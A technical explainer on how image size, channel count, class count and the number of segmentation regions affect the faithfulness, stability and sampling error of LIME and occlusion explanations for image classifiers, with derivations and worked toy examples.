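# How input size, channel count and class count affect the reliability of LIME and occlusion explanations

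## LIME, occlusion and the three measures of input complexity

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and occlusion are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Both methods hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and record how its output changes. Neither needs the classifier's internal weights, so both work on any model that accepts images and returns scores. Occlusion dates from 2013 and LIME from 2016. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) still counts LIME among the most prominent methods that treat the model as a black box.

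A LIME or occlusion explanation is local, meaning that it covers one prediction on one image rather than the classifier's general behaviour. It assigns a number to each part of the image, and a high number means that the part raised the target score. The target score is the output being explained, usually the probability of one class or its logit (the raw value before softmax converts scores into probabilities).

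Suppose a classifier is given a four-by-four-pixel greyscale image that is black except for a white two-by-two square in the top left corner. It gives the class "square" a probability of 0.9 when all four white pixels are visible and 0.1 when any of them goes dark. A correct explanation of the 0.9 assigns all the importance to those four pixels. This is obvious because we know the classifier's rule. Nobody knows the rule a trained neural network follows, which is the main reason explanations of its output are hard to judge.

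### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for text, tables and images alike. For images they separated what the classifier receives, which is an array of pixel values, from what the explanation refers to, which is a list of regions. A region, or superpixel, is a connected patch of similar pixels that LIME shows or hides as one unit. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the default image version step by step:

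1. **Segment.** An algorithm called quickshift groups pixels that are close in both position and colour, and so cuts the image into d regions.
2. **Hide.** LIME makes n altered copies of the image, the perturbed samples. For each copy it tosses a fair coin per region. The region either stays as it was or takes on a fill value, by default its own mean colour.
3. **Query.** The classifier runs once on each copy and returns n target scores. The default n is 1,000.
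4. **Weight.** Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. **Fit.** LIME fits a linear model, the surrogate, that predicts the target score from which regions were visible.
6. **Read off.** Each region's coefficient in the surrogate is its importance. The usual display highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients.

The weight in step 4 has a simple form. If a copy has s of its d regions hidden, its weight is

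$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A copy with a tenth of its regions hidden gets a weight of about 0.98, a copy with half of them hidden about 0.50, and a copy with nine tenths hidden about 0.02. Only the share of hidden regions enters the formula. It makes no difference which regions they are or how many pixels they cover.

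Step 5 is a weighted ridge regression. Write $z_{ij}=1$ if region j is visible in copy i and 0 if not, and $y_i$ for the target score of that copy. LIME then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The last term pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its strength λ is 1 by default, and at that value the term has little effect when n is much larger than d.

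In the toy image, let the four regions be the four quadrants and let the fill value be black. The target score is then 0.1, plus 0.8 if the top left quadrant is visible. Because this rule is already linear, LIME returns a coefficient of almost exactly 0.8 for that quadrant and zero for the others. With the default fill, which is the region's mean colour, hiding the all-white quadrant would change nothing, and the only region that matters would get a coefficient of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important region can get a coefficient near zero whenever the fill resembles what it replaces.

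In the 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues drew the number of visible regions uniformly at random and then drew which regions those would be, instead of tossing a coin for each region. This produced nearly intact and nearly blank copies far more often than coin tosses would. They also greyed out hidden regions, and in their image example they kept only ten regions in the surrogate. That example was a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. LIME explains each class with a separate surrogate, and the one for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which explains why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

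### How occlusion works

Occlusion is older and simpler than LIME. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a network located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They had trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, then moved the square and repeated.

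In general terms, occlusion places a square window of side w over the top left corner of the image, replaces the pixels under it with a fill value, and runs the classifier. It records the drop in the target score,

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with the patch replaced}),$$

as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it. The window then moves by a fixed number of pixels, the stride s, from left to right and from top to bottom, and the recorded drops form a heat map. There is no random sampling and no regression. The grey square is only one choice of fill: *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant from 2014 that covers the patch with random pixel values.

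On the toy image, a black two-by-two window with a stride of one pixel has nine positions. Four touch the white square and produce a drop of 0.8, while the other five produce no drop. The map highlights the correct corner but is somewhat blurred, because the four high-scoring windows together cover nine pixels, only four of which are white.

Zeiler and Fergus tested a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong internal response is therefore a poor guide to what decides the output, whereas occlusion measures the output directly. The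 published evidence was three photographs, which illustrate the method but are too few to establish how often its maps are right.

### Faithfulness, stability, robustness and cost

People who call an explanation reliable may mean any of several things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation identifies what the model relied on for its prediction. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition in the main experimental comparison of LIME and occlusion across datasets. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local faithfulness, which means that the surrogate should match the model's behaviour near the image being explained. They tested this on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME recovered more than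 90% of them.

For images, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a large, crude cue such as a snowy background, but weaker evidence that it can expose small or scattered ones.

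Stability is how similar a method's explanations are across runs with different random seeds. LIME depends on n × d coin tosses, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Occlusion involves no randomness, so the same image, classifier, window, stride and fill value always give the same map. Occlusion is therefore perfectly stable, but this doesn't show that its maps are correct.

Robustness is how similar the explanations stay when the image itself changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey describe a standard measure called max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a distance r of the original. Terms vary in this area, and He and colleagues use "stable" for this property. They tried to alter CIFAR-10 photographs imperceptibly so that the classifier's output stayed the same while the explanation moved to a small square in the top left corner. This worked against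 most of the explanation methods they tested. LIME resisted it but averaged only 0.51 on their faithfulness tests, where a perfect score is 1, so an explanation can be robust without being very faithful to the model. The test probably overstates LIME's robustness, because the altered images were built to fool a different, gradient-based method and then reused on LIME.

Computation limits both LIME and occlusion, and it can be counted in forward passes, each of which is one run of the classifier on one image. LIME needs one pass for each of its n perturbed images, and occlusion needs one for each window position plus one for the unaltered image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain an Inception prediction with LIME. Hardware has improved a great deal since, but the trade-off is the same. Extra passes let LIME average out more of its random sampling noise and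 let occlusion use a finer stride, but anyone with thousands of images to explain will have to give up some of both. A comparison that gives one method many more passes than the other partly measures the effect of the extra passes.

### Input size, channel count and class count

A classifier receives an image as an array of H × W × C numbers, where H and W are the image's height and width in pixels and C is its number of channels. A greyscale image has one channel and an ordinary colour image has three (red, green and blue). The classifier assigns each image to one of K classes. He and colleagues measure the complexity of image data by input size, number of channels and number of classes. Their comparison uses three standard datasets.

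| Dataset | Content | Array given to the classifier (H × W × C) | Input values | Classes (K) | Original size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 32 × 32 × 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 10 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | colour photographs | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 200 | 64 × 64 |

Their main result is that LIME becomes less faithful as the data become more complex, while occlusion stays faithful. It is hard to tell from the table which property is responsible. Of the three measures, only the channel count changes between MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the images also change from white digits on a plain background to photographs of animals and vehicles. Between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the number of pixels grows 49-fold and the number of classes 20-fold. ResNet18's accuracy also falls, from 95.0% on CIFAR-10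 to 65.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

The last column adds another complication, because enlarging a Tiny ImageNet picture multiplies its 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values by about twelve without adding detail. An enlarged thumbnail and a sharp photograph can have the same H and W, but results on one may not apply to the other.

### Pixels and regions

Input size also affects the two methods differently. Occlusion uses a window measured in pixels, so if the window and stride stay fixed, a larger image has more window positions and each window covers a smaller share of the image. LIME fits a regression on regions, with d coefficients and an intercept, so the number of terms does not depend directly on H, W or C.

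Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, which quickshift divided into about 60 regions on average. Each photograph has 89,401 pixels, so a typical region held about 1,500. If a 32 × 32 image were also divided into 60 regions, each would hold about 17 pixels. The smaller image has 87 times fewer pixels, but LIME would fit a regression of the same size to both, with 60 coefficients estimated from 1,000 samples. Tripling the channels doesn't change the number of coefficients either, because LIME hides a region in all its channels at once.

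Apart from any change in the classifier itself, input size can therefore affect LIME's estimates in only two ways. One is through the segmentation, since an algorithm tuned for large photographs may divide a small image quite differently. For example, Garreau and Mardaoui had to lower quickshift's kernel size on CIFAR-10 to get wider regions. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) argue more generally in *DSEG-LIME* that poor segmentation makes LIME's explanations less consistent.

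What each region contains also affects LIME's coefficients. If the white square in the toy image moves to the centre, each quadrant holds one white pixel. The classifier's rule is unchanged, and hiding any one quadrant still lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. But if all samples count equally, LIME now gives each quadrant a coefficient of 0.1, where the single quadrant got 0.8 before. The score is high only when all four quadrants are visible, which happens in one copy out of sixteen, so showing any one of them usually makes no difference. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, for detectors of this kind, when a shape spreads over p regions, each receives roughly 1/2^(p−1) of the full effect. Runs of LIME on an MNIST digit matched this prediction.

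The size of the overlap does not affect the coefficients. If a boundary shifts by a single pixel and a sliver of the shape falls into a neighbouring region, each of the two regions gets half the original coefficient, even though one still contains nearly all of the shape.

Some predictions cannot be explained by any segmentation of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model uses the tint of the whole picture, which no list of visible and hidden regions can express, regardless of image size.

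## Why LIME's estimation error grows with the number of image regions

LIME randomly chooses which regions to hide in each sample, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Sampling error is the distance between the coefficients of one run and the values they would settle at with unlimited samples. The number of regions d has only a small direct effect on this error. The larger problem is that finer regions can shrink the coefficients until they are small compared with the error.

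Treating all samples equally and setting the ridge penalty λ to zero simplifies the algebra and changes the result little. LIME weights a sample by its share of hidden regions, and with many regions that share is nearly always close to a half. With 50 regions, about two thirds of the samples have weights between 0.40 and 0.60, and the uneven weighting reduces precision about as much as discarding 5% of the samples would. The default penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1% when n is 1,000.

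### What the coefficients estimate

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the value that each coefficient approaches as n grows. When the kernel is wide, meaning that the bandwidth ν is so large that all samples count equally, their formula reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\big(E[f \mid z_j=1]-E[f]\big).$$

Here f is the target score of a perturbed image, $z_j=1$ means region j is visible, and E is the average over all $2^d$ combinations of visible and hidden regions. Each region is visible in half of these combinations, so E[f] lies midway between the average score with region j visible and the average with it hidden. The coefficient is therefore the difference between those two averages.

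In the toy image with the white square in the centre, the score averages 0.15 over all sixteen combinations and 0.20 over the eight in which a given quadrant is visible. LIME's coefficient for that quadrant is twice the difference, or 0.1, whereas hiding the quadrant in the intact image lowers the score by 0.8. The two numbers differ because LIME averages over images with about half their regions missing. Its coefficient measures how much a region typically adds to the score of such an image, which may be much less than the intact image's score drops without it.

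The same quantity appears in voting theory as the Banzhaf value. It measures a voter's power as the average change in the outcome when that voter joins a coalition, counting every coalition of the other voters equally. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Kernel Banzhaf* that an equal-weight regression over all $2^d$ combinations returns exactly the Banzhaf values. With regions in place of voters, this regression is the wide-kernel limit of LIME, so their results on how many samples such a regression needs also apply to LIME.

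### The variance of one coefficient

The classifier's output on a perturbed image splits into a part that the best linear surrogate can fit and a remainder r that it cannot:

$$f(z)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_j+r(z).$$

Let σ² be the average of r² over all combinations of visible and hidden regions. Across these combinations, r averages zero and is uncorrelated with the visibility of any single region. In a random sample of n combinations, however, some correlation arises by chance. If r happens to be higher in the samples where region 7 is visible, the regression attributes the difference to region 7.

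To find the size of this error, replace each $z_{ij}$ by $u_{ij}=z_{ij}-\tfrac12$, which is +½ for a visible region and −½ for a hidden one. When n is much larger than d, the error of the estimated coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ is approximately

$$\hat\beta_j-\beta_j\approx\frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{ij}r_i ,$$

where the 4 comes from dividing by the variance of a fair coin toss, which is ¼. Each term of the sum has mean zero. Its variance is σ²/4, because $u_{ij}^2$ is always exactly ¼. The n terms are independent, so their sum has variance nσ²/4, and multiplying by (4/n)² gives 4σ²/n.

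Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) derived the same expression using a Bayesian method in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*. The variance in their derivation, which includes LIME's weights, is 4s²/(π̄n), where s² is the weighted mean squared residual and π̄ is the average weight. If all the weights are equal, π̄ cancels and the variance becomes 4σ²/n.

A small correction accounts for the other coefficients that the regression has to estimate from the same samples. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the expected excess squared prediction error of a regression on d normally distributed inputs as σ²d/(n−d−1). No other distribution of inputs can bring it below σ²d/(n−d+1). With coin tosses, an error of size e in one coefficient adds e²/4 to the squared prediction error. Dividing Mourtada's total equally among the d coefficients therefore gives

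$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta_j)\approx\frac{4\sigma^2}{n-d-1}.$$

This is an approximation, because coin tosses are not normally distributed and r is a fixed function of the sample rather than independent noise. Strictly, the expected error for coin tosses is infinite, because there is a tiny chance that two regions will be visible and hidden together in all n samples, and a regression without a penalty could not then separate their effects. With 1,000 samples that chance is negligible, and LIME's ridge penalty removes the problem anyway.

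The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. At n = 1,000 it is 0.065σ for 50 regions and 0.071σ for 200, an increase of 9%. Quadrupling the number of regions therefore hardly changes each coefficient's precision, provided σ stays the same and n remains much larger than d. With 900 regions and 1,000 samples, the standard error would be about 0.20σ.

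Slack and colleagues tested whether variances of this kind describe LIME's real behaviour on images. They divided each image into 20 regions, fitted LIME with 100 samples and calculated an interval that should contain the true coefficient 95% of the time. They treated the coefficients from 10,000 samples as the true values. On four ImageNet classes and seven MNIST digits, the intervals contained these values between 91% and 97% of the time. The theory therefore holds well at 20 regions, but they did not test it on hundreds.

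### A linear output causes no sampling error

If the output is exactly linear in the regions, r is zero everywhere, so σ and the standard error are zero for any d. Any d + 1 samples, none of them redundant, determine the intercept and all d coefficients exactly. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated these coefficients for a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixel values. Each region's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its fill value. The coefficients do not depend on the bandwidth. They ran LIME five times on an MNIST digit with such a classifier, and the coefficients agreed with the formula.

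A deterministic classifier can still cause random error in LIME's estimates. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, explain how this happens in regression generally. They drew two small sets of points from a curve, with no noise, and fitted a straight line to each. The two lines differed because each set covered different parts of the curve. When the points came from a straight line instead, both fits were identical. Without noise, a linear fit has sampling error only when the inputs are random and the response is nonlinear.

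When each region can only be on or off, a departure from linearity is always an interaction, meaning that the effect of one region depends on which others are visible. Curvature in the classifier's response also creates interactions. For example, if the probability of "dog" levels off once most of the dog is visible, each part of the dog matters less when the other parts are visible.

The two versions of the toy image have the same d, so they show how much the interactions matter. With the white square in one quadrant, LIME makes no sampling error except a trace from the ridge penalty. With the square moved two pixels to the centre, the best linear surrogate explains only 27% of the variance in the score and σ is 0.17. At n = 1,000, each coefficient of 0.1 then has a standard error of about 0.01, a tenth of its value.

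Trained networks differ as widely. Slack and colleagues estimated how many samples LIME would need to reach a chosen precision on images of the handwritten digit 4, each with 20 regions. At the loosest precision they tried, the estimate ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples depending on the image, and at tighter ones from 200 to 20,000. The number of regions and the classifier were the same throughout, so the difference between images came from σ. Choosing n from the number of regions alone therefore gives too few samples for some images and far too many for others.

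### An effect spread over all the regions

Suppose that the visible parts of an image together raise the target score by 1, and that this effect is spread evenly over d regions. Each coefficient is then 1/d. To stand out from the sampling error by a factor of t, the coefficient must be at least t standard errors in size. When n is much larger than d, that means

$$\frac1d\ge t\cdot\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge 4\sigma^2t^2d^2 .$$

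A factor of 2 is too lenient here because LIME compares many regions at once. If 50 regions have no effect, there is a 68% chance that at least one will score more than two standard errors above zero. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance is 7% for 50 regions and 24% for 200. The following figures use t = 3 and σ = 0.1.

| Regions (d) | Each coefficient | Standard error at n = 1,000 | Coefficient ÷ standard error | Samples needed for a ratio of 3 |
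|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0065 | 3.1 | 900 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0067 | 1.5 | 3,600 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.7 | 14,400 |

LIME's default of 1,000 samples is just enough at 50 regions. At 200 regions, the typical error is larger than the coefficient, so the five regions that LIME highlights would be determined mostly by chance. The standard error hardly changes from row to row, but the coefficient halves each time the number of regions doubles. Halving the error to match takes four times as many samples.

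These numbers depend on σ staying at 0.1 as the regions get smaller, which is a pessimistic assumption. With many small regions, every coin-toss sample shows close to half of the image, so the samples differ less from one another and the scores may too. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that the scores flatten in this way between 50 and 200 regions. If σ falls in proportion to 1/√d, the required n grows only in proportion to d, from 900 at 50 regions to 3,600 at 200.

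It can grow even more slowly than that. If the score is a smooth function of the share of the image that is visible, σ falls in proportion to 1/d, as the coefficients do, so their ratio stays constant. Finer regions then require no extra samples until d gets close to n. The quadratic growth in the table applies to a classifier whose score still depends on particular combinations of regions, however small the regions are.

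This problem also arises only if the effect is spread over many regions. If five regions carry 0.2 each and the other 195 carry nothing, then at σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 each of the five is 28 standard errors above zero. Important regions become harder to find when the object itself is divided into more regions, whereas extra regions in an irrelevant background only give LIME more opportunities for a false positive.

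### An object that the classifier must see whole

A harder case is a classifier that recognises an object only if every part of it is visible. Let q be the number of regions that contain part of the object, and let the score be 1 when all q are visible and 0 otherwise. The wide-kernel formula shows where Garreau and Mardaoui's coefficient of about $1/2^{q-1}$ per region comes from. All q regions are visible together with probability $2^{-q}$, or $2^{-(q-1)}$ if one of them is already visible, so

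$$\beta_j=2\big(2^{-(q-1)}-2^{-q}\big)=2\cdot2^{-q}=\frac{1}{2^{q-1}} .$$

The score is almost always 0 and occasionally 1. Its variance is $2^{-q}(1-2^{-q})$, of which the linear surrogate explains $q\,4^{-q}$. Subtracting gives

$$\sigma^2=2^{-q}-(q+1)\,4^{-q}\approx2^{-q}.$$

The surrogate therefore leaves nearly all of the variance unexplained once q is more than a few. The standard error is approximately $2\cdot2^{-q/2}/\sqrt n$, and dividing the coefficient by it gives the signal-to-noise ratio

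$$\frac{\beta_j}{\text{standard error}}\approx\sqrt n\;2^{-q/2}.$$

The ratio is the square root of $n\,2^{-q}$, the expected number of samples that show the whole object. Only those samples carry any information about the object's location, so their number determines the precision.

Now let the object fill a tenth of the image, so that q = d/10.

| Regions (d) | Object regions (q) | Each coefficient | Expected samples showing the whole object, of 1,000 | Signal-to-noise ratio | Samples needed for a ratio of 3 |
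|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.063 | 31 | 5.6 | about 290 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.0 | about 9,200 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.03 | about 9.4 million |

At 50 regions LIME finds the object easily, with fewer than its default number of samples. At 100 regions the result depends on which samples are drawn. In about 38% of runs no sample shows the whole object, so every score and every coefficient is 0. If exactly one sample shows it, that sample also shows about 45 of the 90 background regions. The regression can barely separate these from the object's ten regions, so all 55 get coefficients of roughly 0.002.

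With 200 regions, 999 runs in 1,000 contain no sample with the whole object. LIME then returns zero for every region, and rerunning it with another seed gives the same zeros. This explanation would score perfectly on a stability check, although it contains no information. Adding the intact image to the samples doesn't help, because the background is as visible in it as the object.

LIME's default weights favour samples with more of the image visible, but in this example they raise the object's coefficients by only roughly 15% at all three values of d. Nearly intact images would help, but LIME includes each region with probability 1/2, so it almost never generates such images when there are many regions. Occlusion uses nearly intact images because it hides one patch at a time.

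Few classifiers are as strict as this detector, which needs all q regions. If a network can recognise a dog from its head alone, its score will vary across many more of the samples. With the strict detector, each additional object region doubles the number of samples required, whereas with the smooth response of the previous example, dividing an object more finely requires no extra samples. A real classifier falls somewhere in the range between these two cases, depending on how many parts it needs to see together, which cannot be determined from d.

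### How many samples the theorems require

Garreau and Mardaoui also proved a general guarantee, which holds for any classifier with a bounded score. It covers LIME without the ridge penalty. Leaving out numerical constants, and taking the score to be a probability, it requires

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

With that many samples, the probability that the estimated coefficients lie at a Euclidean distance of ε or more from their limit is at most η. This distance is the square root of the summed squared errors of all the coefficients, so the theorem covers a whole explanation, whereas the variance above concerns one coefficient. As before, n is the number of samples, d the number of regions and ν the bandwidth of the weights.

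The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples but does not show that LIME fails with fewer, so the seventh power does not mean that doubling the number of regions makes LIME need 128 times as many samples. With 50 regions, the default bandwidth of 0.25, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the full bound, with its constants, is about 10^49 samples. LIME can evidently produce repeatable coefficients with far fewer, as it did with 1,000 in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments.

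The number is so large because the proof allows for the worst case at each step:

1. To obtain the coefficients, LIME inverts a matrix of averages estimated from the samples. The inverse can magnify errors by a factor proportional to d, and this factor enters the bound squared.
2. The inverse multiplies a list of averages whose length can be as large as √d. To keep the final error below ε, the matrix must therefore be accurate to within about ε/d^(5/2).
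3. The inequality for random matrices on which the proof relies needs a number of samples proportional to d² divided by the square of that accuracy. This gives d² × d⁵ = d⁷.

The factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ likewise comes from the smallest weight a sample could receive. At the default bandwidth it is about 6 × 10^27, although samples with weights that small almost never occur.

Garreau and Mardaoui remark that the magnification in the first step does grow in proportion to d, so a proof along these lines could not do much better. The growth comes from coding visible and hidden regions as 1 and 0, which ties the intercept to every other coefficient. Liu and colleagues code them as +½ and −½ instead, which makes the matrix over all combinations a multiple of the identity and removes the magnification. They prove that on the order of d log d samples are enough to make the regression well behaved. With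 at least that many samples, their bound on the summed squared error shrinks in proportion to d/n, as 4σ²d/n does. The bound also depends on how far the output is from being additive, though they fit no intercept and so count the average output as part of the misfit.

They tested the method on eight tabular datasets with 8 to 241 features, using decision-tree models for which they could calculate the exact values. They allowed 20 samples per feature and drew each combination together with its opposite, which improves accuracy. The median squared error was at most 0.12% of the squared length of the true answer, even on the largest datasets. So for these models, a number of samples proportional to d was enough to keep the total error low. This is good evidence that the seventh power comes from the proof rather than the regression, although tree models on tabular data may have weaker interactions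 than an image network.

The d log d result is also consistent with the strict detector's need for 9.4 million samples, because it controls the error relative to the part of the output that the surrogate misses, and for that detector the missed part is enormous compared with the coefficients. *GLIME* (2023) derives another sufficient number for regularised LIME, of order $d^5\,2^{4d}$, which grows even faster than the number the detector requires. Only a lower bound or a measured failure can establish that LIME needs a given number of samples.

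### Sampling error and misfit

The quantity σ measures misfit, the gap between the classifier's output and the best surrogate, which does not depend on the number of samples n. The ratio σ/√n determines the sampling error, which vanishes as n grows. Slack and colleagues prove that as n goes to infinity, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, while the error term converges to the squared bias of the surrogate.

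The strict detector gives the intact image a score of 1. With unlimited samples and a wide kernel, the surrogate predicts (q + 1)/2^q for that image, which is 0.19 when the object covers five regions and 0.01 when it covers ten. Millions of samples would determine the coefficients to several decimal places, but the surrogate would still fit this score poorly. The coefficients would, however, rank the object above the background. For a linear classifier, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the surrogate reproduces the intact image's score exactly.

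Misfit can also make LIME credit the wrong features. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue in *Regional Explanations* that an explanation of one prediction should give no importance to a feature that does not influence that prediction, either directly or through other features. They find that LIME breaks this rule even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their example is a model that relies on one pair of inputs when a switching input is below zero and on a different pair when it is above. LIME's explanation of a case on one side of the switch also credits the inputs that matter only on the other side.

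The same thing can happen with image regions. Suppose a classifier relies on region B whenever region A is visible, and on region C whenever A is hidden. The score for the intact image is 1. Hiding only B lowers it to 0, and hiding only C doesn't change it. But A is hidden in half of LIME's samples, and in those the score depends only on C. With unlimited samples, LIME gives B and C the same coefficient of 0.5 and gives A a coefficient of 0, even though A determines which of the two the classifier uses.

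At n = 1,000 the standard error in this example is only about 0.02, so repeated runs would give nearly the same wrong answer. Comparing the surrogate with the classifier on the intact image would not reveal the error either, because the coefficients add up to 1, which is also the classifier's score. Someone would find the error only by hiding region C alone and seeing that the score does not change.

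## How the sampling scheme and the segmentation change LIME's error

The error formulas so far assume that LIME hides each region independently with probability 1/2. The share of regions left visible then has a standard deviation of 1/(2√d), where d is the number of regions. This is 7 percentage points at 50 regions and 3.5 at 200. Among 1,000 perturbed samples, the most complete one typically shows about 73% of the regions when d is 50 and 61% when d is 200. LIME is supposed to describe the classifier near the intact image, but at high region counts it is fitted almost entirely to images with about half their regions hidden. Researchers have tried to improve on this by changing how LIME draws and weights its samples and how it divides the image.

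### Scores that flatten as regions multiply

*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a hyena, which the classifier recognised with 99.46% probability. With 50 regions, the scores of the 1,000 perturbed samples varied enough for LIME to identify some regions as important. With 100, 150 and 200 regions, the scores bunched together, the coefficients shrank, and the heat map became steadily less distinct.

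Two numbers describe the change. Range coverage is the spread of the scores relative to the score of the intact image,

$$RC=\frac{Q_{99}(y)-Q_{1}(y)}{f(x)},$$

where $Q_{99}$ and $Q_1$ are the 99th and 1st percentiles of the scores. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the d coefficients divided by their mean. If it is close to zero, LIME has given every region nearly the same importance.

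Neither range coverage nor the coefficient of variation measures error directly, so a low value is only a warning sign and a high value does not guarantee an accurate explanation. If every region adds the same small amount to the score, range coverage falls in proportion to 1/√d and the coefficient of variation is zero, but LIME's explanation is exactly right. If no region affects the score, sampling noise alone can produce a large coefficient of variation, because the mean in the denominator is close to zero.

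The main test used the first 150 images of an ImageNet object-localisation dataset. Each image was split into 50, 100, 150 and 200 regions by searching over one quickshift setting, and LIME ran ten times on each segmentation with n = 1,000. For some images, very low range coverage and nearly uniform coefficients occurred together. In the worst examples at 200 regions, almost every score was close to zero. The results are scatter plots without averages, so they show that the failure happens but not how much worse a typical image gets between 50 and 200 regions.

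The fill value also affects the scores, which can bunch at either end of the range depending on how much of the evidence the fill destroys. For a photograph of an indigo bunting in 84 regions, the mean-colour fill left most scores near the top of the range, presumably because the classifier still recognised a bird with half its regions smoothed over. A black fill spread the scores over the whole range.

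### Stratified sampling and its correction factor

The proposed remedy is stratified sampling. For each sample, LIME first draws a probability q uniformly between 0 and 1 and then shows each region with probability q. Every number of visible regions from 0 to d is now equally likely, much as in the 2016 version of LIME. To compensate for the change, each sample's weight is multiplied by a correction factor that depends on v, the number of visible regions:

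$$c(v)=\frac{(d+1)\binom{d}{v}}{2^d}.$$

This is the probability of getting v visible regions with coin tosses, divided by the probability of getting v with the new sampler.

On the 150 images, stratified sampling covered the score range well, and the surrogate's R² (the share of the variance in scores it explains) was higher on average than with coin-toss sampling. When coin-toss sampling already gave an adequate spread of scores, the two methods produced similar explanations. The hyena heat maps, each averaged over ten runs, highlighted the same part of the image at all four region counts.

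However, the correction factor cancels most of what the new sampler adds. At 200 regions, the factor is 11 for a sample with 100 visible regions and about 6 × 10^−11 for a sample with 150. The nearly intact images widen the range of scores, but they have almost no weight in the regression. With unlimited samples, the corrected method would return the same coefficients as ordinary LIME.

When the number of samples is limited, LIME's unequal weights also waste most of them. They reduce n samples to the equivalent of about n√(πd)/(d + 1) equally weighted ones, where d is the number of regions. For n = 1,000, that is 246 at 50 regions and 125 at 200. At 200 regions, about 175 samples carry 99% of the weight, fewer than the 201 terms the surrogate has to fit. The surrogate can then match almost any scores for those samples, which raises R² without improving the explanation. For the same reason,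 some of the extra variation among the coefficients at 200 regions is probably noise, although noise alone would not keep highlighting the same part of the hyena picture.

Leaving out the correction would help far more with the strict detector, which recognizes an object only when all q of its regions are visible. If the object covers 20 of 200 regions, coin tosses almost never show it whole, but the uncorrected stratified sampler does so in 48 of 1,000 samples on average. With equal weights, each object region then gets a coefficient of 6/((q + 1)(q + 2)), or 0.013, instead of 0.000002, and the background still gets zero. Fewer than 5,000 samples would be enough to find the object at three standard errors, compared with 9.4 million. However, the coefficients would no longer have the same meaning as LIME's, since they average over images with anywhere from none to all of their regions visible.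 *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* mentions this version but does not test it.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, another widely used explanation method, goes further in this direction. It fits the same kind of linear surrogate to the same kind of perturbed images, and *GLIME* shows that only two things differ from LIME: there is no ridge penalty, and a sample with v visible regions has the weight

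$$\pi(v)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{v}\,v\,(d-v)}.$$

An image with d regions has $\binom{d}{v}$ combinations with v regions visible, so their total weight is (d − 1)/(v(d − v)). At 200 regions, the combinations with one region hidden have about 50 times the total weight of those with exactly half hidden. The weight is infinite for the intact image and the fully hidden one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

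With all combinations included, the coefficients are Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the regions one by one. For the strict detector, the score changes only when the last object region is revealed, so each of the 20 object regions gets 1/20. LIME's coefficient for the same region is 25,000 times smaller.

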